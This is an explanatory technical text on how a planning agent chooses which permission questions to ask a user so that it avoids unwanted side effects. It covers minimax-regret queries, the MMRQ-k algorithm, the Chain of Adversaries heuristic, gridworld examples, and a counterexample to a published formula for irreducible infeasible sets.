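DomPolicies gives the agent a list of dominating policies and the unknown features they change. In their 2018 setting, Zhang and colleagues let the agent ask one query about at most k of those features. They assume that the agent has no probabilities for the answers and that an answer about one feature reveals nothing about the others.

### The value of the plan after an answer

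Let Φq be the set of features the agent asks about, and Φc the set of unknown features the user would actually let it change. After the answer, the agent may change only the unknown features that belong to both sets. The value of its plan is then

u(Φq, Φc) = max { V^π : π ∈ Π_{Φ_?^A ∖ (Φq ∩ Φc)} }

The subscript on Π again lists the features that the policies must not change. Here, these are all the unknown features except the ones the agent asked about and the user freed.

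Suppose the user would let the agent change b1 and d2 but not the carpet. If the agent asks about the carpet and b1, it learns only that it may change b1. No route changes only b1, so the agent takes the long detour π0, worth −10. If it asks about b1 and d2 instead, it can take π2, worth −4. The difference of 6 comes from the choice of question alone.

The formula needs a fallback such as π0, because u is undefined if the user refuses everything and the agent has no permitted policy. This is why the 2018 method needs a safe policy to start from.

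### Pairwise regret, maximum regret and the minimax-regret query

To compare two queries Φq and Φq′, the agent looks for the user's wishes under which Φq does worst relative to Φq′. The difference is the pairwise maximum regret:

PMR(Φq, Φq′) = max over Φc ⊆ Φ_?^A of [u(Φq′, Φc) − u(Φq, Φc)]

The maximum regret of Φq is its pairwise maximum regret against whichever query of the same size makes it look worst:

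MR(Φq) = max over Φq′ ⊆ Φ_rel with |Φq′| = k of PMR(Φq, Φq′)

The minimax-regret query is the one whose maximum regret is smallest:

Φq^MMR = argmin over Φq ⊆ Φ_rel with |Φq| = k of MR(Φq)

Pairwise regret depends on the order of the two queries. For example, suppose k is 1 and the two queries are the carpet and d2. If the agent asks about the carpet, the worst case is a user who locks the carpet and would have freed d2. The agent gets −10 instead of −6, a regret of 4. If it asks about d2, the worst case is a user who locks d2 and would have freed the carpet. The agent gets −10 instead of −2, a regret of 8.

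Zhang and colleagues describe the calculation as a game against an imaginary adversary, who sees the agent's query and then picks both the rival query and the user's wishes to make the gap as large as possible. The adversary is only a way of finding the worst case, and the real user is not trying to cause regret.

### Why the adversary only needs to pick a policy

A direct calculation is slow. With k = 2 there are six possible queries in the switch example. To score one of them, the agent would compare it with five rivals under each of the 128 possible versions of the user's wishes, which makes 640 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues replace these with a search over the dominating policies:

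MR(Φq) = max over π′ ∈ Γ with |Φ_rel(π′)| ≤ k of [V^π′ − max { V^π : π ∈ Π_{Φ_?^A ∖ (Φq ∩ Φ_rel(π′))} }]

The adversary picks a dominating policy π′ that changes at most k unknown features. Of the unknown features, the agent may then change only those that it asked about and that π′ also changes. The regret is the value of π′ minus the best value the agent can get under this restriction.

Zhang and colleagues justify this in a few sentences, by observing that the adversary would not want any feature outside its own query to be free. The full argument is as follows, assuming there are at least k relevant features. (If there are fewer, the agent can ask about all of them and has no regret.)

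1. Take any rival query Φq′ and any set Φc of features the user would free. Let π′ be the best policy available to an agent that asked Φq′. It is the best policy with every unknown feature outside Φq′ ∩ Φc locked, so it is a dominating policy. It changes only features in Φq′, so it changes at most k.
2. Now suppose the user frees only the features that π′ changes. The rival can still use π′, and no better policy has become available to it, so its value is still V^π′. The agent that asked Φq has the same permissions as before or fewer, so its value stays the same or falls. The gap between them is therefore at least as large as it was.
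3. The agent that asked Φq may now change only the features in Φq ∩ Φ_rel(π′), so the gap equals the expression in square brackets. No choice of rival and wishes can therefore give a larger gap than the largest such expression.
4. The adversary can also achieve every one of these gaps. For any dominating policy π′ that changes at most k unknown features, it picks a rival query that contains all of them, adding other relevant features if necessary to make up k, and has the user free only the features π′ changes. The rival's best policy is then π′. The two sides of the formula are therefore equal.

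Step 2 matters most. A feature that the adversary frees but does not use can only help the agent.

The policy π′ that gives the largest gap is the adversarial policy for the query. The agent can find it without solving any new linear programs, because Γ already contains the best policy under any set of permissions. The agent searches Γ for the best policy that changes nothing outside Φq ∩ Φ_rel(π′). In the switch example, it checks at most five policies for each query.

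### Regret in the switch example

With the invented values from the previous section, the results are:

| Query | Adversarial policy | Its value | Best the agent can do | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **k = 1** | | | | |
| carpet | π4 | −6 | −10 | 4 |
| b1, b2 or d2 | π1 | −2 | −10 | 8 |
| **k = 2** | | | | |
| carpet and d2 | π2 | −4 | −6 | 2 |
| carpet and b1 | π2 | −4 | −10 | 6 |
| carpet and b2 | π2 | −4 | −10 | 6 |
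| any pair without the carpet | π1 | −2 | −10 | 8 |

If the agent can ask about only one feature, it should ask about the carpet, and if it can ask about two, it should add d2. In the second case, the adversary chooses a user who allows changes to b1 and d2 but not to the carpet. The agent learns that it may open d2 and takes π4, so its regret is only the value it loses by not moving b1. Asking about b1 instead of d2 is worse because moving b1 doesn't help unless the agent can also open d2.

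When k = 1, only policies that change at most one unknown feature matter, so the agent always asks about the feature it would gain the most value from being allowed to change. Its maximum regret is the gain from the next best feature.

With these values, the agent would not ask about b1 and b2, the question in the slides by Zhang and colleagues. That pair has a maximum regret of 8. Even if the user had already freed d2, the pair's maximum regret would be 4, compared with 1 for the carpet and b1. The boxes become worth asking about once the user has freed d2 and locked the carpet. If the user then accepts another one-feature query, the agent should ask about b1, which has a maximum regret of 1, rather than b2, which has a maximum regret of 2.

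### Why not compare worst outcomes?

The maximin rule, a more familiar way to be cautious, picks the option with the best worst outcome. It can't help the agent choose a question here because every question has the same worst outcome, in which the user refuses everything and the agent is left with π0 and a value of −10. This is true even of a question about b3, which could never help. Regret separates the questions because it excludes losses that no question could have prevented. If the user locks everything, the agent gets −10 but its regret is zero.

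Maximin and minimax regret also differ on ordinary choices. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, compares them for a planner who must give everyone one of two medical treatments and knows only a range for how well each works. For example, if treatment A helps between 40% and 50% of patients and treatment B helps between 30% and 90%, the maximin choice is A, because its worst case is better. But A could help up to 50 percentage points fewer patients than B, while B could help at most 20 points fewer than A, so the minimax-regret choice is B.

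Zhang and colleagues adapted their definitions from Regan and Boutilier, who worked on preference elicitation, in which a system questions users to learn what they want. Their 2009 paper, *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, applied the minimax-regret criterion to an agent that knows only an upper and a lower bound on each reward. The agent asks questions of the form "is this reward at least b?", and each answer tightens one of the bounds. The statistician Leonard Savage had suggested the criterion decades earlier, without endorsing it.

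Regan and Boutilier compared agents that planned by maximin with agents that used minimax regret. Both kinds of agent did better when they asked about rewards that were very uncertain and mattered to the current solution. In 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, the regret-based agent found a provably optimal policy in fewer than 100 questions on average. After the first few questions, its policies even had better worst-case values than the maximin agents' policies, because it asked more informative questions. In a problem about sharing computing resources between two servers, the regret-based agent asked about only 12% of the rewards, while the maximin agent asked about 68%.

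These results are good evidence that regret is useful for choosing questions, though the users were simulated and always answered truthfully. Maximin was also quicker to compute. The Michigan problem differs in one important way. Zhang and colleagues measure regret against other questions, whereas Regan and Boutilier measure it against the best policy the agent could follow if it knew the true rewards.

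*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) finds that maximin has a similar weakness when used to train AI agents. An agent trained by maximin can still learn the wrong goal if some training situations offer a low return whatever it does. A user who refuses everything creates that kind of situation.

### When expected value is the better criterion

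A designer who can estimate how likely the user is to free each feature could instead choose the question with the highest expected value. If every feature in the switch example is equally likely to be free, this method also favours asking about the carpet and d2. But suppose experience with this user leads the designer to put the chance of a free carpet at 10% and the chance for each box and door at 90%, independently. Asking about the carpet and d2 then raises the expected value by about 4.0, compared with about 5.2 for b1 and d2. Minimax regret ranks b1 and d2 joint last, because the carpet might be free, however unlikely that is.

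The designer does not need a precise estimate here, because with the other chances at 90%, b1 and d2 is the better pair as long as the chance of a free carpet is below about 37%. A designer who is confident that the chance is below 37% should use expected value, and one who cannot say whether the chance is 10% or 60% has a good reason to use regret. Manski similarly holds that averaging makes sense if the decision maker finds it credible to put probabilities on the possibilities.

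*On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) lists the practical trade-offs between using probabilities and using regret. With probabilities, a system can use what it already knows about users and cope with mistaken answers, but the probabilities can be hard to collect and to compute with. Regret requires only a list of possibilities and gives a guarantee, but it does not deal naturally with mistaken answers. In the switch example, asking about the carpet and d2 guarantees that no other two-feature query would have left the agent more than 2 better off, whatever the user's wishes.

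Probabilities can also lead an agent to neglect rare cases that matter. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe a mouse that learns to find cheese in mazes, with the cheese usually in the top-left corner. If exceptions are rare enough, a mouse that always heads for the corner has a nearly perfect average score. They prove that training to maximise the average score can produce such a mouse, and that training to minimise the maximum expected regret cannot, provided the training comes close enough to its objective. In their experiments, regret-based training was more reliable but sometimes still produced the wrong goal. Designers run a similar risk if they trust a prior that makes a free carpet almost impossible and the user would have allowed the agent to change the carpet.

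Zhang and colleagues also measure expected regret, supposing that the user frees each unknown feature with probability p. When p is very low, asking rarely helps, so the choice of question matters little. For values of p that are not extreme, the minimax-regret query does better than Chain of Adversaries, a greedy heuristic for the same worst-case problem. They do not compare it with the query that maximises expected value, which would do at least as well on average if the probabilities were right, so the test does not show how much expected value the minimax-regret query gives up.

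### Regret is measured against questions of the same size

At k = 1 the adversary cannot use π2 or π3, because no single answer could permit either policy, so asking about the carpet has a maximum regret of 4. The definition does not count the loss of 6, relative to full knowledge of the user's permissions, that the agent suffers if the user forbids changing the carpet but would allow changes to b1 and d2.

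Viappiani and Boutilier score a question by the regret that remains after the least helpful answer, measured against the best choice available with full knowledge. In the switch example at k = 1, this gives the carpet a score of 6 and each of the other features a score of 8. At k = 2, the scores are the same as in the table because no dominating policy changes more than two unknown features.

The two measures can pick different questions. Suppose the user has refused the carpet, but there is also a rug, with a route across it worth −5.5. At k = 1, Zhang and colleagues' definition gives the rug a maximum regret of 4 and d2 a maximum regret of 4.5, so the agent asks about the rug. Measured against full knowledge, the rug's maximum regret is 6 and d2's is still 4.5, so the agent would ask about d2. If the agent can ask only one question, the rug is the better choice, because no single question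 could have made π2 available. If the user might accept another question, d2 is a better start, because the agent could then ask about a box.

Because regret compares each question with its rivals, adding features that the agent never asks about can change which question it chooses. Suppose the carpet is unknown again, k is 2 and there are no boxes. The agent asks about the carpet and the rug, which has a maximum regret of 4, rather than the carpet and d2, which has 4.5. If someone then adds boxes b1 and b2, the maximum regret of asking about the carpet and the rug rises to 6, because the rival question could now be b1 and d2. The agent switches to the carpet and d2, even though neither question lets it move a box and both are worth exactly what they were before.

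Decision theorists call this a failure of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) describes it as a well-known property of minimax regret. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that adding a suitable option can turn any decision that is best in some scenario into the minimax-regret choice, so someone could manipulate the result with an artificial option. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) notes that the problem never arises with maxmin expected utility, a rule related to maximin. A designer who adds an object to the Michigan agent's model may therefore change what the agent asks about the objects already there. The agent also cannot reuse a score from one room in another. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) notes that a bound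 on regret for one set of options does not usually hold for a different set.

A useless question can also have a low score. Suppose the only routes are π2, π3 and the long detour. With k = 1, no single answer can make a better route available, so every question has a maximum regret of 0 and the agent ends up with −10 whatever it asks. Measured against full knowledge, every question has a regret of 6. A designer can calculate this second figure by removing the condition |Φ_rel(π′)| ≤ k from the formula. If it is large, the agent has a reason to ask the user to allow more features in its query.

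## Searching for the least-regret question: the exact algorithm and a quicker heuristic

To find the minimax-regret query, the agent could score every set of k relevant features and keep the best one. With k = 4, there are 210 such sets for ten relevant features and 91,390 for forty. To score each set, the agent has to search its list of dominating policies for the best reply to every policy the adversary might pick, so a list of 1,000 policies can mean a million comparisons per set.

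The exact algorithm from Zhang and colleagues, MMRQ-k, finds a query as good as the one exhaustive search would find, but scores fewer sets of features. It can skip sets because scoring one query can show that certain others are no better, and because the agent can often leave some relevant features out of the search.

### Query dominance

For a query Q and a policy π, gap(Q, π) is the agent's regret if it asks Q and the adversary picks π. The agent may then change only the unknown features that Q asks about and π changes. The maximum regret MR(Q) is the largest gap(Q, π) over the policies the adversary can pick.

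Suppose the agent has scored Q and found its adversarial policy π. Q dominates another query Q′ if

Q′ ∩ Φ_rel(π) ⊆ Q ∩ Φ_rel(π)

In words, Q′ covers no feature changed by π that Q doesn't already cover. (The term has nothing to do with dominating policies.) The theorem states that if Q dominates Q′, then MR(Q′) ≥ MR(Q). The proof takes three steps:

1. The adversary could also answer Q′ with π, so MR(Q′) is at least gap(Q′, π).
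2. Against π, the agent that asked Q′ has the same permissions as the agent that asked Q, or fewer. It can do no better, so gap(Q′, π) is at least gap(Q, π).
3. Since π is the adversarial policy for Q, gap(Q, π) equals MR(Q).

In the switch example with k = 2, asking about the carpet and d2 has a maximum regret of 2, and the adversarial policy is π2, which changes b1 and d2. The pair b2 and d2 also shares only d2 with π2, so its maximum regret must be at least 2. (The true value is 8.) The agent gets this bound by comparing two short lists of features, without searching the policies. It needs to store only the features that each adversarial policy changes.

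### Sufficient feature sets

The second theorem lets the agent skip a feature and every query that includes it, instead of skipping queries one at a time as dominance does.

A set Φ of at least k relevant features is sufficient if, for every k-feature query inside Φ, the adversarial policy changes no unknown features outside Φ. The theorem states that the best query inside a sufficient set is as good as the best query anywhere. Zhang and colleagues only sketch a proof, but a full one follows quickly from dominance. Let Q* be a minimax-regret query, which may include features outside Φ.

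1. Take the part of Q* that lies inside Φ. It has at most k features. If it has fewer, add other features from Φ until there are k, and call the result Q.
2. Let π be the adversarial policy for Q. Because Φ is sufficient, every unknown feature that π changes is in Φ.
3. Any feature that Q* shares with π is therefore in Φ, and so it is also in Q. This means that Q dominates Q*.
4. By the dominance theorem, MR(Q*) ≥ MR(Q). No query has a smaller maximum regret than Q*, so the two are equal, and Q is a minimax-regret query inside Φ.

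In the switch example, the carpet, d2 and b1 form a sufficient set for k = 2, so the agent can ignore b2. Intuitively, the adversary can always do at least as much damage with the other three features.

### MMRQ-k step by step

The agent can't tell in advance which sets are sufficient, so it starts with k features and adds more until the set passes the test. In slightly condensed form:

```
 1  Q ← any k relevant features
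 2  Φsuf ← Q;  agenda ← {Q};  checked ← ∅;  evaluated ← ∅
 3  while agenda is not empty:
 4      Q ← any query in agenda
 5      if no query in evaluated dominates Q:
 6          compute MR(Q) and its adversarial policy π
 7          Φsuf ← Φsuf ∪ Φ_rel(π)
 8          add Q to evaluated
 9      add Q to checked
10      agenda ← all k-feature subsets of Φsuf that are not in checked
11  return the query in evaluated with the smallest MR
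```

The key step is line 7, which adds to Φsuf any feature the adversary uses that the agent hasn't considered. Line 10 then adds the new queries that feature makes possible. The loop ends when the adversary brings in no new features and the agent has dealt with every query it can build from the existing ones.

On the switch example with k = 2, starting from the carpet and d2, the agent scores three queries:

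| Query | Maximum regret | Adversarial policy | Φsuf afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| carpet and d2 | 2 | π2 | carpet, d2, b1 |
| carpet and b1 | 6 | π2 | carpet, d2, b1 |
| b1 and d2 | 8 | π1 | carpet, d2, b1 |

The first adversarial policy adds b1, and the other two add nothing. The agent scores three of the six pairs, never considering b2, and returns the carpet and d2.

The theorem requires every query inside Φsuf to have an adversarial policy that stays inside Φsuf, but the agent skips dominated queries in line 5 without finding their adversarial policies. The answer is still correct. Suppose the agent skipped the query Q built in step 1 of the proof because an evaluated query Q₂, with adversarial policy π₂, dominates it. The agent added all of π₂'s unknown features to Φsuf in line 7, so any feature that Q* shares with π₂ is in Q. Because Q₂ dominates Q, any feature that Q shares with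 π₂ is in Q₂. Any feature that Q* shares with π₂ is therefore in Q₂, so Q₂ dominates Q*, and the agent has already scored Q₂.

The choice of starting query affects only how much work the search takes. If the agent starts with b1 and b2, the worst possible choice, the adversary first brings in the carpet and then d2, and the agent has to consider all six pairs. It can then skip two or three of them by dominance, depending on the order.

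The saving can be much larger on the layout with n carpets where the best route crosses only c1, the next best only c2, and so on. With k = 2, if the agent asks about c1 and c2, the adversary picks a user who locks both and frees c3. Those three carpets are sufficient, so the agent can ignore the other n − 3. With 20 carpets, an agent that starts with c1 and c2 scores only three of the 190 possible pairs.

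### Chain of Adversaries

Zhang and colleagues' implementation starts the exact search from a query found by a quicker method they call Chain of Adversaries, which can also replace that search. They adapted it from Viappiani and Boutilier's 2009 work on recommender systems.

In the original problem, a system shows a user k products, such as flats for rent, without knowing exactly what the user values, and the user picks a favourite. The set's maximum regret is the largest possible difference in value, across all the tastes the user might have, between the best product in the catalogue and the best product shown. Finding the best set is slow, so Viappiani and Boutilier build one greedily. They start with the single product that has the smallest maximum regret, then repeatedly add the product an adversary would choose to maximise the current set's regret, until the set has k products.

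The greedy method has no guarantee, and it does badly in one example with five products. Each product has two scores, and the system doesn't know how much weight the user gives to each score. The safest single product has middling scores on both, although it is no user's favourite. The greedy method starts with this compromise and ends up with a pair whose maximum regret is 0.45, while the best pair's is 0.07. The best pair leaves out the compromise, because two products that suit different tastes already cover most users.

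In the Michigan version, the agent builds up a list of features to ask about. Starting with an empty query Q, it repeats two steps:

π̃ ← argmax of gap(Q, π′) over π′ in Γ with |Φ_rel(π′) ∪ Q| ≤ k

Q ← Q ∪ Φ_rel(π̃)

In each round, the agent first finds the policy it would most regret not being able to use, ignoring policies that would push the query Q past k features. It then adds to Q all the unknown features that this policy changes. The agent stops when Q has k features or when a round adds nothing. Every round but the last adds at least one feature, so the number of rounds grows at most linearly with k.

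On the switch example with k = 2, the agent first picks π1, which is worth 8 more than the long detour, and adds the carpet to the query. In the second round, π2 and π3 would bring the query to three features, exceeding the limit, so only π4 offers a gain, and the agent adds d2. The resulting query, the carpet and d2, is the minimax-regret query.

The heuristic can stop with fewer than k features. If π4 did not exist, the second round would find nothing to add, and the query would contain only the carpet. MMRQ-k needs k features to start, so a programmer who passes it this result should first add other relevant features until there are k. Adding features can't raise a query's regret, because it can only give the agent more permissions.

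### A route on which the heuristic fails

Suppose the agent must pass through two stages to reach its goal. In stage one it can cross carpet c1 with no penalty or go around it with a penalty of 10. In stage two it can cross c2 with no penalty, cross c3 with a penalty of 1, or go around both with a penalty of 20. All three carpets are unknown features, and the agent may ask about two of them. These numbers are invented, but Zhang and colleagues give a similar three-carpet example.

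There are six dominating policies:

| Carpets crossed | Value |
|---|---|
| c1 and c2 | 0 |
| c1 and c3 | −1 |
| c2 | −10 |
| c3 | −11 |
| c1 | −20 |
| none | −30 |

In its first round, Chain of Adversaries finds the policy with the highest value, which crosses c1 and c2. That fills the query, so the agent asks about c1 and c2 and never considers c3. The maximum regrets of the three possible queries are:

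| Query | A worst case | What the agent gets | What it could have had | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c2 and c3 | user locks c3, frees c1 and c2 | −10 | 0 | 10 |
| c1 and c2 | user locks c2, frees c1 and c3 | −20 | −1 | 19 |
| c1 and c3 | user locks c3, frees c1 and c2 | −20 | 0 | 20 |

The best question is about c2 and c3, even though the two carpets are substitutes. No sensible route crosses both, so permission for one makes permission for the other nearly worthless. But the detour in stage two carries the largest penalty on the map, 20, and asking about both carpets gives the agent two chances to avoid it. If the agent asks about c1 and c2 instead, a single refusal can leave it with that penalty. If it asks about c2 and c3, it always incurs a penalty of 10 for going around c1, but it incurs the 20 only if the user refuses both carpets, in which case no question could have helped.

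The heuristic misses this because it adds all of a policy's features at once, as if the user would allow them all. MMRQ-k corrects this even when it starts from the heuristic's answer. The adversary responds to c1 and c2 with a policy that crosses c3, so the algorithm adds c3 to Φsuf. The agent then scores the other two pairs and returns c2 and c3.

The agent could add one feature per round, as Viappiani and Boutilier add one product per round, but this fails when two permissions are useful only together. It works on this route, where the agent first picks c2, which saves 20, and then c3, which would save 19 if the user refused c2. But if the user has already refused the carpet and π4 does not exist, neither b1 nor d2 alone gains the agent anything, so the one-at-a-time version picks neither. The Michigan version picks both b1 and d2 in its first round.

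The same difficulty rules out a guarantee that exists for a related problem. Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, point out that if a system has probabilities for the user's tastes and wants the set of products with the highest expected value, a greedy method comes provably close to the best set. This is because the problem is submodular, meaning that each added product is worth less the more products the set already contains. Questions about side effects aren't submodular, even for a designer with probabilities, because a question about b1 is worth nothing on its own but has value once the agent also asks about d2.

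### The 2018 tests

Zhang and colleagues compared six methods on a 6 × 6 grid with ten randomly placed carpets, each an unknown feature:

| Method | How the agent chooses its query |
|---|---|
| Brute force | Scores every set of k relevant features |
| MMRQ-k | Uses the exact algorithm above |
| Chain of Adversaries | Uses the greedy heuristic |
| Random, relevant | Picks k relevant features at random |
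| Random, unknown | Picks k unknown features at random |
| No query | Asks nothing |

The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and must turn off a switch in the top-right corner, moving up, right or diagonally. It may make one query before it starts moving. Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 trials, which differed only in where the carpets were.

To compare trials, they used a normalised regret:

(MR(Q) − MR(best query)) / (MR(useless query) − MR(best query))

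The best query scores 0, and a useless query, which covers only irrelevant features or features the agent already knows about, scores 1. On the two-stage route, the maximum regret is 10 for the best query, 19 for the heuristic's query and 30 for a useless one, so the heuristic's query scores (19 − 10)/(30 − 10), or 0.45. The measure shows what fraction of the possible improvement a method misses, but not how large that improvement is. On these grids it is modest, since the penalty for each step is at most 1 and the clear route along the edge takes ten steps or fewer.

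MMRQ-k found a minimax-regret query in every case, as the theorems guarantee. The heuristic often found the best query when k was small, but it fell behind MMRQ-k as k grew. The gap closed again as k approached ten, because nearly any query then covers most of the carpets.

The number of relevant features mattered in a similar way. If there are no more than k of them, the agent can ask about all of them, so every method that looks only at relevant features finds an optimal query. If there are slightly more than k, even a random choice among them may happen to be a good one, because there are few possible queries (only five with five relevant features and k = 4). In Zhang and colleagues' results for k = 2 and k = 4, MMRQ-k's lead was largest at k = 4 with all ten features relevant, where there are 210 possible queries. In their three-page summary, they add that random queries and no query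 did considerably worse than either MMRQ-k or the heuristic.

These results support using the exact algorithm when the agent has to be selective about what it asks, though they come from one kind of map, a small grid where carpets are the only unknown features.

### Computing time

Chain of Adversaries was the fastest of the three serious methods, and brute force was by far the slowest. Zhang and colleagues show brute-force times only for k up to 3. MMRQ-k could hardly have been faster than Chain of Adversaries, because their implementation runs that heuristic first to get its starting query. As a result, if the designer stops MMRQ-k early, the best query it has scored so far is at least as good as the heuristic's.

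All three methods first need the dominating policies or the relevant features, and the agent gets both from DomPolicies. With ten relevant features, DomPolicies may have to solve up to 1,024 linear programs, while there are at most 252 queries of any one size to score. For larger problems, the heuristic reduces the time spent choosing a query but not the time spent running DomPolicies.

Later research on the recommendation problem suggests a way to speed up the exact search. Toffano, Viappiani and Wilson (2021), in *Efficient Exact Computation of Setwise Minimax Regret for Interactive Preference Elicitation*, build sets of products one product at a time and store the user tastes that were worst for the sets already scored. For each partial set, a solver checks whether any completion could keep the regret below the best figure so far for all the stored tastes. If none could, the algorithm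 skips them all. Choosing three products out of 50 took 116 seconds by brute force and 0.6 seconds with this check, with the same scoring routine.

The Michigan agent could use a version of this idea. Before it scores a query in full, it could calculate the query's gap against each adversarial policy it has already found, and skip the query if any gap is at least as large as the smallest maximum regret so far. This rule skips every query that dominance skips, and sometimes more. In the switch example, the agent scores the carpet and d2, finds a maximum regret of 2 and stores π2. The gap for the carpet and b1 against π2 is 6, so the agent skips that pair and scores only b1 and d2. The answer is still exact, for the same reason that it is when MMRQ-k skips queries. The check requires one search of the policy list for each stored adversary, while dominance only requires comparing two short lists.

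Even with good pruning, an exact search becomes slow as k grows. On a database of student flats, Toffano and colleagues needed 0.19 seconds for sets of two and 172 seconds for sets of five. On a larger housing database, they could not finish the search for sets of four. The search is therefore easier when the user is willing to answer only two or three questions at a time.

### Users who answer at random, and doors the agent can close again

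Zhang and colleagues simulated a user who frees each unknown feature with probability p. On average, the heuristic did worse than MMRQ-k for non-extreme values of p, but it caught up as p neared 1.

The two-stage route shows why. If the user gives permission for each carpet independently with probability p, asking about c1 and c2 raises the expected value of the agent's plan by 30p, because each permission saves a full detour. Asking about c2 and c3 raises it by 20p + 19p(1 − p), because c3 is useful only when the user refuses c2. The second question is better on average if p is below 9/19, or about 47%. At p = 0.2, the first question gains 6 and the second about 7. At p = 0.9, they gain 27 and about 20. The heuristic assumes the user will agree to everything, so it does well with users who agree to nearly everything.

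The agent may open revertible doors as long as it closes them before the end. These doors give it more to ask about, because "may I open d2?" and "may I leave d2 open?" are now separate questions.

Zhang and colleagues report that adding such doors increased MMRQ-k's advantage, though they give no figures. In their example, the agent using Chain of Adversaries uses both of its questions to ask whether d2 is locked and whether it would have to close d2 again, so that it might go through and leave the door open. The agent using MMRQ-k asks whether d2 is locked and whether the carpet is locked. Closing a door takes only one extra step, so permission to leave it open is worth very little, whereas the carpet gives the agent another route to the switch if the user won't let it open the door.

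## Asking when no safe policy is known

The regret method needs a permitted policy to fall back on in case the user refuses everything, and in the 2020 setting the agent has none.

Giving "no safe policy" a very low value, say −1,000, often doesn't fix the method when the agent asks about one feature at a time. If every route changes at least two unknown features, every question has a maximum regret of 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer one question to another. This happens in the earlier case, where both useful routes needed a box and d2.

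In the 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues aim instead for the fewest questions on average. Let p_F(φ) be the probability that the user would free the unknown feature φ, which they assume the agent knows, and let p_L(φ) = 1 − p_F(φ) be the probability that the user would lock it. As in the 2018 paper, the answers are independent. The agent works through a loop:

1. Choose an unknown feature and ask the user about it.
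2. Move the feature to the free or the locked set.
3. Solve the linear program with all the remaining unknown features locked. If it has a solution, stop and follow that policy.
4. Solve it again with all the remaining unknown features free. If it has no solution, stop and tell the user that the agent cannot reach the goal safely.
5. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

The program requires the agent to reach the goal. Zhang and colleagues write ⊤ for the outcome in step 3 and ⊥ for the outcome in step 4. The rule for choosing a feature in step 1 determines how many questions the user has to answer.

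### Two covering problems

The 2020 paper's main example has four unknown features and two dominating policies. Policy π1 changes φ1 and φ2, and π2 changes φ1 and φ3. Neither policy changes φ4, so the agent never needs to ask about it.

No safe policy exists once every dominating policy has at least one locked feature. Here it is enough for the user to lock φ1, or to lock both φ2 and φ3. This is a covering problem. The agent has a list of sets, one for each policy, and it needs the locked features to include at least one member of every set. Zhang and colleagues call the list S_rel:

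S_rel = { Φ_rel(π) : π ∈ Γ }

⊥ holds exactly when every set in S_rel contains a locked feature.

The condition ⊤, that a safe policy exists, holds once the user has freed all the unknown features that some policy changes. This requires completing one set, whereas a covering problem requires choosing at least one element from every set. Zhang and colleagues turn the condition into a covering problem by using irreducible infeasible sets. An irreducible infeasible set is a set of unknown features for which no safe policy exists if the user locks them all and frees the rest, but one does exist if the user also frees any one of them. The example has two, {φ1} and {φ2, φ3}. If S_IIS is the list of these sets, then ⊤ holds exactly when every set in S_IIS contains a free feature.

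The idea comes from linear programming, where a program's constraints may contradict one another. Chinneck's *Feasibility and Infeasibility in Optimization* describes an irreducible infeasible system as a set of constraints that has no solution but gains one when the analyst removes any single constraint. As *A Branch and Cut Algorithm for the Halfspace Depth Problem* (2009) explains, the analyst has to delete at least one constraint from every such system to make the program solvable, and usually wants to delete as few as possible. The agent cannot just choose the smallest deletion, because it can remove the constraint on a feature only if the user gives permission to change that feature.

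The test for ⊤ is correct. If the user has freed every feature that some policy changes, then each irreducible infeasible set contains a free feature, because locking the set blocks that policy and so the set must include a feature the policy changes. If instead every policy still changes some feature the user has not freed, then locking all the unfreed features would block every policy. Removing features from that collection one at a time, as long as locking the rest still blocks every policy, leaves an irreducible infeasible set with no free feature.

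After each answer, the agent updates both lists. If the user frees φ, the agent crosses out every set in S_IIS that contains φ, and deletes φ from the sets in S_rel, since it can no longer help to block anything. If the user locks φ, the agent does the reverse. In the example, the first answer has these effects:

| Answer | S_rel (policies not yet blocked) | S_IIS (obstacles not yet removed) |
|---|---|---|
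| None yet | {φ1, φ2}, {φ1, φ3} | {φ1}, {φ2, φ3} |
| φ1 free | {φ2}, {φ3} | {φ2, φ3} |
| φ1 locked | no sets left, so ⊥ | an empty set, {φ2, φ3} |
| φ2 free | {φ1}, {φ1, φ3} | {φ1} |
| φ2 locked | {φ1, φ3} | {φ1}, {φ3} |

The agent stops when either list has no sets left, so it doesn't have to solve the two linear programs after every answer. If a list instead contains an empty set, the agent can never finish covering that list, as with S_IIS after the user locks φ1.

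### The published formula for irreducible infeasible sets is wrong

The agent gets S_rel from DomPolicies, but it still has to work out S_IIS. Zhang and colleagues give this formula:

S_IIS = { Φ ⊆ Φ_rel : |Φ ∩ Φ′| = 1 for every Φ′ ∈ S_rel }

Under the formula, an irreducible infeasible set shares exactly one feature with each policy. This holds in the paper's example, but it does not follow from the paper's definition, as a case with three policies shows.

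Suppose three policies change features {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}. A single feature belongs to only two of the policies, and any larger set contains both features of at least one policy. No set shares exactly one feature with each policy, so the formula returns nothing. But {1, 2} is an irreducible infeasible set by definition, because locking features 1 and 2 blocks all three policies and freeing either one makes a policy possible again. The same is true of {2, 3} and {1, 3}, so the formula should return three sets.

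This breaks the stopping test. The agent concludes that a safe policy exists when S_IIS is empty, but here S_IIS is empty before the agent has asked anything. It would stop at once, try to solve the linear program for its policy, and find that the program has no solution.

The formula can also return some of the sets and miss others, which is harder to notice. Imagine two clean rooms side by side, with the agent below them and the switch above. Each room has a carpet at its entrance and another at its exit, and a fifth carpet joins the two rooms. There are four routes:

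| Route | Carpets crossed |
|---|---|
| Through the left room | left entrance, left exit |
| Through the right room | right entrance, right exit |
| Left room, then right | left entrance, middle, right exit |
| Right room, then left | right entrance, middle, left exit |

The formula finds two obstacles, the pair of entrances and the pair of exits. It misses the set of the left entrance, the middle and the right exit, because the third route crosses all three, and it misses the mirror image of that set for the same reason. Now suppose the user frees the left entrance and the right exit. Both obstacles on the agent's list contain a free carpet, so the agent concludes that it has a safe policy. But although it can enter the left room and could leave the right one, it has no permission to go from one to the other. It needs one more "free" answer, about any of the other three carpets.

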